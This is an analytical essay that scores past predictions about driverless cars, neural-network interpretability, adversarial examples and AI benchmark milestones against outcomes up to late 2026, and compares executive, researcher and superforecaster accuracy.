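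The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked when machines would be able to drive trucks, and the median answer is still in the future. Some trucks already run without drivers. In December 2026 a software firm extended its record-keeping tools to driverless trucks from Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. But machines are still a long way from driving trucks in general as well as people do.

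| Claim | Due | As worded | As understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson: his son won't need a driving test | Late 2019 | Failed | Failed |
| Baidu: self-driving cars on the roads | December 2018 | Borne out | Failed |
| Baidu: mass production | December 2020 | Failed | Failed |
| Musk: fully autonomous Teslas ready | 2018 | Failed | Failed |
| Musk: Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Failed | Failed |
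| Ford: a fleet without steering wheels | 2021 | Failed | Failed |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides autonomous | 2021 | Failed | Failed |
| Holman: self-driving cars on the road | 2020 | Borne out | Failed |
| Cruise: driverless taxis in San Francisco | End of 2019 | Failed | Failed |
| AI researchers: truck driving | Still to come | Undecided | Undecided |

Several of these predictions are company targets, so they deserve some leniency. Musk is harder to excuse because he kept repeating the same forecast. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) counted eleven years in a row in which Musk predicted unsupervised driving for the following year.

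In December 2026 Musk took the unusual step of giving a probability, saying he was "99% confident" that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. Minutes later he was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning one of the company's driverless cars. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.0001 if he is right and about 0.98 if he is wrong.

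### Eighteen misses out of eighteen?

Brooks often shows a slide of twenty predictions by industry figures. He took them from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017 (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*). Eighteen of them were due by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he reported that none had come true, either on time or late.

That record is remarkable even for an industry with reasons to exaggerate, but Brooks's strictness may have produced it. Driverless Future's collection includes the predictions that he mentions by name. A few of the vaguer predictions look more accurate if a car counts as driverless whenever nobody sits at the wheel, even if it works in only one area and can request advice from a remote person.

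Holman's prediction is one of them, since Waymo had cars without a human driver in Chandler, Arizona, during 2019. In 2015 the US transportation secretary expected driverless cars to be in use all over the world within ten years. They were in use by 2025, but only in certain cities, so this prediction is *partly borne out*. Daimler's chairman, Dieter Zetsche, said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles, perhaps without a steering wheel, could be on the market by 2025. Zoox, which Amazon owns, was giving rides in such vehicles that year, although nobody could buy one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made his prediction too late to be included on Brooks's slide. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO* (2017) reported that he said in October 2017 it would take "no more than four years to have fully autonomous cars on the road", and Waymo's cars satisfy that wording too.

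Anyone who promised a product was wrong even on the looser reading. Nissan said in 2013 that consumers would be able to get a fully autonomous car by 2020, and that it would cope with city traffic without the detailed maps that Google's cars needed. Jaguar Land Rover's research director expected fully autonomous driving in its cars by 2024. BMW did launch the car it had announced as the self-driving iNext, but it needed a driver. Brooks's "none" is therefore a little harsh, but only on the predictions that made the weakest commitments.

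Companies that made more modest promises came closer to keeping them. Honda said in 2017 that it would have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it missed that deadline by about three months.

### Were the sceptics right?

Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, warned in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5. His warning is *borne out*. It was bolder than it looks now, because his audience had been hearing dates like 2020. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, thought a car able to drive anywhere was decades away. His prediction is *undecided*, since only one decade has passed, but nothing so far contradicts it.

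Other cautious forecasters were less accurate. The parts maker Bosch said in March 2017 that Level 4 driving would not come before 2025, according to VOA. That prediction is *borne out* for cars that people can buy, but it *failed* for taxis if Waymo's count as Level 4. In 2018, just outside the period, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, expected fully autonomous vehicles on ordinary roads in three to five years, while China's industry minister, Miao Wei, expected large-scale commercial use in eight to ten. China Daily's *Self-driving cars may appear sooner than expected* (2018) has a headline that matches Li's forecast, but the minister's range, 2026 to 2028, looks much more realistic.

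The best forecast of 2017 was a moderate one from the consulting firm McKinsey, quoted by Gizmodo Australia. McKinsey thought that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, at first only for certain uses in certain places. It also said that proving them safe might take years, because engineers would have to expose them to many uncommon situations. All of these predictions were *borne out*.

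Brooks made the most detailed sceptical forecasts, in *My Dated Predictions* (2018). He attached "no earlier than" dates to most of them. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, and it succeeds if the event never happens, so a pessimist can score well without knowing much. In January 2018, though, these dates contradicted what Ford, GM and Lyft were telling investors. The table scores five of the predictions twice, first on a strict reading that requires a service that never needs remote human help, then on a looser one that allows remote advice.

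| Event | No earlier than | Strict reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Borne out | Borne out |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Borne out | Borne out |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up points | 2032 | Undecided | Failed |
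| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village | 2035 | Undecided | Undecided |

Brooks says he has never altered the dates, but his January 2020 copy lists 2022 for the taxis with fixed stops. The verdict is the same with either year. The 50-city prediction looks likely to hold. Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026, and even if all of them are among the 100 biggest in the US, it would have to add 36 more in fifteen months for the prediction to fail.

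Brooks made a riskier prediction, that some major city would ban human drivers from a substantial area by 2031. By mid-2026 he thought this prediction was "in grave danger", because no city except perhaps Singapore had considered such a ban. So his clearest likely mistake was being too optimistic.

### A taxi that looked driverless

Whether Brooks's 2032 prediction was wrong depends on how the service is defined. He wrote that a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, would come no earlier than 2032, even within a restricted area. His standard was the service that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not mark himself wrong, saying that people were assisting the cars remotely and that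 the cars would still stop in fewer places than a human driver would.

He had some grounds for this. In January 2019, well before Waymo reached San Francisco, he added a note that "truly" driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent the condition to save the forecast. But the note rules out remote operation, and Waymo denies that anyone operates its cars remotely. Its spokesman told Hiltzik (2026), a columnist, that the software on board is always in control and that a person can't drive the car remotely. When the software can't work out what to do, it prompts a person to choose between several possible paths. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the car can reject the person's choice.

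How often cars get remote help matters more than what to call it. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that reports put it at once every one to two miles, and a year later that people believed it was every few miles. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for the figure in 2026, and all of them refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's regulator has since published data showing that Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the state in the third quarter of 2026, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles.

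The number may leave out requests that a car sends while it is moving. Waymo's staffing gives a rough check. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week. Those agents work 11,760 hours a week in total. At the rate Brooks gave in 2025, one request every mile or two, each agent would have to answer a new one every 10 to 20 seconds. At the Californian rate, each would handle fewer than two an hour. The true rate may be somewhere in between, but Brooks's figure looks much too high.

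Readers complained about how Brooks scored his predictions. One commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion opened by calvinfo on the forum Hacker News, accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. That figure is less relevant than it sounds, because a disengagement is when a test driver or the system switches off the automation, not when a car asks for advice. Another reader, in an earlier discussion on the same forum, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), objected that Brooks's standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. This objection is more serious, because Brooks has never said how rare the help would have to be.

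One can try to work out a threshold from Brooks's reasoning. He argues that remote help matters because the economic promise of driverless taxis was that nobody would have to pay a driver. Waymo has 3,000 cars and 70 agents on duty, or about 43 cars per agent. It also pays cleaners, and gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open, but it has removed most of the labour Brooks was talking about.

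His best evidence for the strict reading is the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some of them requested confirmation from remote agents first. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections across the city, which shows that the service depends on those agents. Federal investigators also found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

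The prediction *failed* as worded, because most people would call a taxi without a driver driverless. If the word means no human help at all, the prediction is *undecided* until 2032. The first verdict seems fairer, particularly since Brooks now accepts Waymo-style services for his 50-city prediction. But if Waymo's taxis count against Brooks, they must also count in favour of Holman and Huang. Neither reading favours the industry, because its promises of private self-driving cars, Ford's fleet and a self-driving majority of Lyft rides fail on both.

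### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. Its cars took about ten years to drive their first 10 million miles, and by August they had driven over 200 million. Growth has been uneven. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began returning them there at the end of July. In the third quarter, its cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California.

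The company reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that the regulator has published in this form. Companies must report any contact, however slight, whereas human drivers seldom report a scraped bumper, so there is no comparable figure for them. Deaths would be easier to compare, but at the usual American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only two or three over Waymo's 200 million miles, too few for a firm conclusion. Waymo's own researchers have compared injuries instead and found far fewer per mile than for human drivers. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that the promise of greater safety was "not holding up with real data", but his examples involved Cruise and an electric car with driver-assistance software.

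Cruise was the first company with a regular service in the centre of a major US city. GM suspended operations in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and disbanded Cruise in December 2024.

Tesla's robotaxi service started in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in Austin, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. By August 2026 the Austin fleet seemed to be running without these monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether this included supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous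 Miles*). According to one tracking site, the fleet has more than 1,300 cars. It includes the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and operates in Austin and Dallas.

Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so its service fits Brooks's 2019 definition less well than Waymo's does. But Brooks underestimated Tesla when he wrote in January 2026 that it was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. The Cybercab was in service by the end of that year.

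Musk's original promise was about cars that people own, and Tesla has made less progress on those. Its Full Self-Driving software for private owners still has "(Supervised)" in its name. The company has said it may deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use them.

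In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were carrying passengers without a driver in large cities by 2025. Baidu's dates of 2018 and 2020 were wrong, but the company eventually built the kind of service it had described.

### What caused the delay?

In 2017 Knight used Nvidia's experimental car to suggest that opacity stood in the way of such cars. If it did, one would expect companies to have postponed launches, or regulators to have stopped them, because the networks couldn't be explained. They gave other reasons. Ammann said Cruise needed more miles of testing. Daimler took what it called a "reality check" in 2019, because making the cars safe had proved harder than it expected and it had begun to doubt that they would earn enough.

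Most of the failures described here had causes that people could identify. Waymo explained the San Francisco gridlock within three days. Its engineers had programmed the cars to request human confirmation at dark traffic signals. This had worked in small outages, but in a large one there were too few people to respond. The school bus case began with a human error. Cruise lost trust partly because it was, according to Brooks, "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems, and an interpretable neural network would not have changed that.

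Opacity may matter more in crashes like one Brooks cites from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of automated driving systems. The car didn't recognise an overturned double trailer, whose lights were in unusual positions, because its training pictures had included nothing like it. Engineers who could read the network might have found the gap in advance. Instead, they have to find such gaps by driving enormous distances or by imagining and simulating each situation. Opacity has therefore probably made testing slower and more expensive, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

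The organisers of the 2017 symposium on interpretability had gone further and written that plain black-box models would not be enough for safe self-driving cars. This prediction is *undecided*. Waymo's cars carry passengers although nobody fully understands their neural networks, but they also rely on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and human help.

There is even less evidence that altered road signs delayed self-driving cars. None of the crashes, suspensions and postponements mentioned here involved an altered sign. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco used a simpler method to disable driverless taxis, placing a traffic cone on the bonnet.

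Rare situations explain much more. McKinsey named them as the obstacle in 2017, and they have caused trouble since. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back. He had to stand in the road to block the Waymo. He thought any human driver would have seen the problem and turned round. Each such situation is rare, but there are a great many of them, and a company has to handle nearly all of them before it can take the driver out. The demonstrations of 2015 misled so many people because driving a chosen route on a good day shows almost nothing about how a car will handle rare situations.

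Money and public patience determined which companies lasted long enough to try. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities, and its two main American rivals of recent years, Cruise and Zoox, also had giant companies behind them, though GM, Cruise's owner, gave up anyway. In San Francisco, the taxis had annoyed the authorities by causing traffic jams and getting in the way of emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Regulation must have slowed some firms, and most of Tesla's taxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. But Waymo was able to satisfy California's strict rules and built one of its largest businesses there.

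Brooks argues in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (2023) that the forecasts caused part of the delay. He says confident promises of cars that needed no help from the road led governments to drop plans for roads fitted with sensors, which could have made automated driving possible sooner. This is plausible but hard to test, since no country built such a network. His comparison with railways weakens the argument somewhat, because he notes that driverless trains are still uncommon even though trains have their own tracks and never need to steer.

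## What the scores show about expert forecasting

Executives' promises about self-driving cars failed more consistently than any other claims of the period. But the promises all concern one technology, so it helps to compare them with experts' claims about explanations, the law and adversarial examples. The table sorts the claims into findings, targets, dated forecasts and undated forecasts.

| Who | Year | Claim | Kind | As worded | As understood |
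|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | Directions carry meaning | Finding | Borne out | Borne out |
| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | Units mean no more than random directions | Finding | Failed | Failed |
| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | Networks learn "uninterpretable" solutions | Finding | Undecided | Borne out |
| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | Adversarial examples are real and general | Finding | Borne out | Borne out |
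| Goodfellow, Papernot and their colleagues | 2014–15 | A fix is within reach | Undated | Failed | Failed |
| Caruana and colleagues | 2015 | Accuracy often costs intelligibility | Finding | Borne out | Partly borne out |
| Lipton | 2016 | After-the-fact explanations can mislead | Undated | Borne out | Borne out |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 2016 | LIME faithfully explains any classifier | Finding | Failed | Partly borne out |
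| DARPA | 2016 | Users will understand an AI's reasons | Target | Partly borne out | Undecided |
| Surveyed researchers | 2016 | AI explains game moves by 2026 | Dated | Borne out | Undecided |
| Surveyed researchers | 2016 | AI drives trucks by 2027 | Dated | Undecided | Undecided |
| Several pessimists | 2016–17 | Networks cannot be understood | Undated | Failed | Undecided |
| Several optimists | 2017 | Networks will be understood | Undated | Partly borne out | Undecided |
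| Lipson | 2016 | People are losing ground to algorithms | Undated | Borne out | Borne out |
| Clune | 2016 | Attackers could steer a car into a billboard | Undated | Undecided | Undecided |
| Clune | 2017 | Part of intelligence may defy explanation | Undated | Too vague to score | Undecided |
| Goodman and Flaxman | 2016 | The GDPR will create a right to explanation | Undated | Borne out | Partly borne out |
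| Wachter and colleagues | 2017 | The GDPR contains no such right | Finding | Partly borne out | Failed |
| Selbst and Powles | 2017 | Articles 13 to 15 provide it | Finding | Borne out | Borne out |
| LeCun | 2017 | Interpretability isn't necessary | Undated | Borne out | Undecided |
| Symposium organisers | 2017 | Black boxes won't suffice for safe cars | Undated | Undecided | Undecided |
| Madry and colleagues | 2017 | Networks can resist a defined class of attacks | Finding | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
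| Lu and colleagues | 2017 | Distance and angle defeat altered signs | Finding | Failed | Failed |
| Domingos | January 2018 | EU rules make deep learning illegal | Dated | Failed | Failed |
| Urmson, Google | 2015 | His son won't need a driving test | Target | Failed | Failed |
| Baidu | 2015 | Self-driving cars on the roads by 2018 | Target | Borne out | Failed |
| Baidu | 2015 | Mass production by 2020 | Target | Failed | Failed |
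| Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Full autonomy ready in 2018 | Dated | Failed | Failed |
| Musk, Tesla | 2016 | Los Angeles to New York by end of 2017 | Target | Failed | Failed |
| Ford | 2016 | A fleet without steering wheels by 2021 | Target | Failed | Failed |
| Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most rides autonomous by 2021 | Dated | Failed | Failed |
| Holman, General Motors | 2016 | Self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Dated | Borne out | Failed |
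| Cruise | 2017 | Driverless taxis in San Francisco by end of 2019 | Target | Failed | Failed |
| US transportation secretary | 2015 | Driverless cars all over the world by 2025 | Dated | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Pratt, Toyota | 2017 | Nobody is close to Level 5 | Finding | Borne out | Borne out |
| Shladover | 2016 | Cars that drive anywhere are decades away | Dated | Undecided | Undecided |
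| Bosch | 2017 | No Level 4 before 2025 | Dated | Failed | Borne out |
| McKinsey | 2017 | Level 4 in limited areas within five years | Dated | Borne out | Borne out |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Taxis with fixed stops, not before 2021 | Dated | Borne out | Borne out |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Taxis in 10 big US cities, not before 2025 | Dated | Borne out | Borne out |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Taxis in 50 big US cities, not before 2028 | Dated | Undecided | Undecided |
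| Brooks | January 2018 | Taxis that stop anywhere, not before 2032 | Dated | Failed | Undecided |
| Brooks | January 2018 | Taxis all over Greenwich Village, not before 2035 | Dated | Undecided | Undecided |
| Brooks | January 2018 | A major city bans human drivers by 2031 | Dated | Undecided | Undecided |

For the claims that networks cannot be understood or that they will be, the first verdict covers networks in general and the second covers the most advanced ones. The scores leave out a few carmakers' forecasts that came up only in passing, most of which also failed.

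Judged by their wording, 15 of the 44 claims were borne out and 15 failed. Judged by what people took the speaker to mean, 11 were borne out and 14 failed. The verdict differs between the two readings for 15 claims, about a third of the total.

### Three patterns, few cases

Experts seem to have predicted the direction of change better than its timing. Eleven forecasts gave a year, now past, by which some form of self-driving would arrive. As their audiences understood them, nine failed, the transportation secretary's came partly true and only McKinsey's was borne out. Driverless taxis did arrive, though, so most of these forecasters were right about the direction. Of the ten undated forecasts, only the hope of a quick fix for adversarial examples failed on the same reading. But six of the ten are undecided, so only four can be compared with the eleven dated ones, which are all about cars.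 The nine failures were also largely a shared industry mistake rather than independent errors.

Brooks and Bosch predicted that driverless services would not arrive before certain years, and none of those predictions, as interpreted here, has failed so far, so naming a year was not in itself the problem.

Claims of impossibility also seem to have held up worse than claims of difficulty. The statement that networks cannot be understood was wrong as worded, and so was Lu's argument, which came close to saying that altered signs could not fool a moving car. Lipson said only that people were falling behind, and Pratt only that nobody was close, and both were right. There are only two cases of each kind, and logic explains much of the difference, because one counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, while a claim that it is hard can still be true after any number of small successes.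 Claims that something was easy, such as the hopes for a quick fix and for LIME, did no better than claims of impossibility.

Executives at Google, Baidu, Tesla, Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Cruise had products to sell, and all nine of their claims failed as understood. Researchers did better overall, but mostly on topics other than self-driving cars. Brooks is the only researcher whose dates for self-driving have been settled. Pratt and Bosch were also in the car business, and their caution was justified. The table therefore doesn't show whether the executives did worse because they had something to sell or because they were forecasting self-driving cars.

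Recent forecasts about language models are a useful comparison because leaders of AI companies had as much commercial incentive to exaggerate as executives working on self-driving cars. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI researchers also expected progress to be too slow. Executives may exaggerate in both industries, but this makes their forecasts only slightly less accurate when the technology is moving fast.

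### A contest with numbers

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group paid for forecasts with stated probabilities, which most of the 44 claims lack. On the platform Hypermind, 60 to 70 people competed to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

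| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Resisting small changes to pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. Both language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, came out above the range. If the ranges had been right and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been

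1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

One good language model can raise both scores, so the questions weren't independent, and the evidence of overconfidence is somewhat weaker than that 5% suggests. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from a respected team that had no such limit, and that team gave only about a one in four chance of a MATH score above 50% by 2026. It happened in 2022.

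Forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH and the actual result was 50.3%, but the size of that miss depended on a single day. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, and until then the record had been about 7%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast would have been too optimistic. The forecasters did underestimate how suddenly a score could jump, but the 38-point gap is not a precise measure of how slow they expected progress to be.

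### Does safety lag behind?

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four results to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety properties advanced slowly.

One benchmark can't show that safety fell behind. The CIFAR-10 result was a mild disappointment, 3.8 points below the forecast but inside the 90% range. The video benchmark, which measures an ordinary capability, also ended within a few points of its forecast. Both of the big surprises involved language and both of the small ones involved pictures, so faster progress in language models explains the results at least as well as slow progress in safety does. CIFAR-10 is also a poor measure of safety in general, because some of its altered pictures fool people too, and because resisting tiny changes to a photograph is a different problem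 from stopping a language model from deceiving its users.

The broader worry may still be right. Robust accuracy had risen by less than a percentage point since October 2020, and later progress was also slow. But establishing it would require many measures of safety, each compared with a measure of capability that received similar effort and money.

### The 352 researchers of 2016

The best record of what researchers expected at the time is a survey from May and June 2016, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). It was sent to 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation didn't mention the topic, to avoid drawing more replies from people with strong views about AI's future. Respondents were cited somewhat less often than non-respondents but were otherwise similar.

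The survey asked when 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, would be feasible for AI. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. At least 24 people answered about each milestone. Half of the respondents gave the years by which it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

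When Alexander graded the milestones in 2023, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. Levermore (2023) graded the same survey and judged that 10 milestones had happened, while the researchers had expected about nine. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner or later.

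That score is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew only the overall pace, and gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22

When Levermore shuffled the researchers' dates at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of the order in which milestones would be reached. But knowing the order added very little to a good guess about the total number reached. Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down probably makes the researchers' forecasts look slightly worse than they were. By his grading, AI had moved faster than expected in writing and programming and slower in games and robotics.

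The grading is also uncertain. Alexander counted the school essay as achieved in 2023, the year of the median forecast, but Levermore judged in February 2023 that it had not happened yet. Precise wording sometimes helps, as in the item on explaining a program's moves, which required an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a plausible one was enough.

### The same questions, six years later

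AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the earlier survey between June and August 2022 with nearly identical questions, and 738 researchers replied. Their forecasts were far less accurate than the earlier ones. By Alexander's grading, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

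Some of these events had already happened when the researchers were asked about them. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 the median researcher did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. The oddness of asking about a milestone already achieved does not by itself explain such errors, because the researchers did no better on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached soon afterwards. The order in which they expected the tasks to be achieved also had little relation to the actual order, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2.

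Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for the difficulty of a task, whatever the current date. If a medium-hard problem always seems about seven years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2023 and people asked in 2022 will say 2029. If the event then happens in 2023, the first group will look very accurate. Between the two surveys, a respondent with a settled view of when a milestone would come should have kept the same date unless there was news, while one who always gave the same number of years would have moved the date by six years. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. If Alexander is right, the good results of 2016 owed a lot to luck.

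The answers about human-level AI give another reason for doubt. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put both questions to 2,778 researchers again in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

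| Survey | Even chance of doing every task | Even chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Changing the question's wording moved the 2016 answer by 77 years. The way respondents were asked to answer also mattered in 2023, when those who named a year for an even chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The surveys' researchers don't know which way of asking is more accurate, so they average the two. Since small changes in wording shifted the answers this much, respondents probably had no firm forecast before the survey.

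### Mathematics, decades early

The survey's 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, so most of the milestones are now due to be graded again. The greatest surprise since 2023 has come from a milestone that they placed among the most distant, which was for AI to routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Alexander gives their median forecast as 2066, and the median when the survey was repeated in 2022 as 2037.

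*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, each solving a known open problem. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

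Proving theorems of publishable quality has clearly become routine. The rest of the milestone is less certain, because people had posed these problems and Alpöge guided the model with patient prompting. Even so, the main part was achieved about 40 years earlier than the median forecast from 2016. That forecast may still have been reasonable, because the median respondent gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2026, and among 32 milestones, a few with such low odds should be reached.

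Forecasters with much more recent evidence were surprised too. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need another 27 years to solve problems of that kind. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 a panel of 277 experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027. If the answer counts as yes, that forecast scores 0.81 on the Brier scale. However, some panellists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, a delay unrelated to AI's abilities. On a question at Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish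 the proof, so Alpöge's proof might not settle it.

### When experts write their forecasts down

The second year of Steinhardt's contest gave a more hopeful result. In 2022 he thought researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters, partly because of conversations he had heard about or taken part in. At least one person had told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. In July 2022 he published his own numerical forecasts. The June 2023 results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell well within his ranges. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. AI experts in a separate tournament ranked third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth, and the Hypermind forecasters last.

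So experts' formal forecasts beat what he had heard from experts informally. He attributed this to effort, a small incentive to be right, and selection, since people who volunteer a forecast may know more. The finding rests on two benchmarks, and everyone had just seen the big miss of 2022. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus instead of with results. The finding is still relevant to the table of 44 claims, because most of them come from interviews, talks and announcements. The same people might have done better if they had been asked for a probability on a precise question and given a week to think.

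That tournament ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on risks such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and they were about equally accurate over all subjects. Typical individuals were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

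People forecasting 2025 did better on benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for that year. Many of the forecasters were fairly junior AI professionals, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a programming benchmark and 20 points too low on a computer security benchmark.

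They did worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. Although they were unusually excited about AI, they expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

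Open Philanthropy (2023) found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament, in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Whether experts are too optimistic about AI therefore depends on what they are predicting.

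Together with the self-driving car predictions and the 2016 survey, these results suggest that experts overestimate machines' progress in the physical world and underestimate it on problems where a computer can check the answer. Adversarial robustness doesn't fit this pattern, because researchers expected faster progress than they got even though a computer can check robustness in minutes.

### Reasons to distrust the lessons

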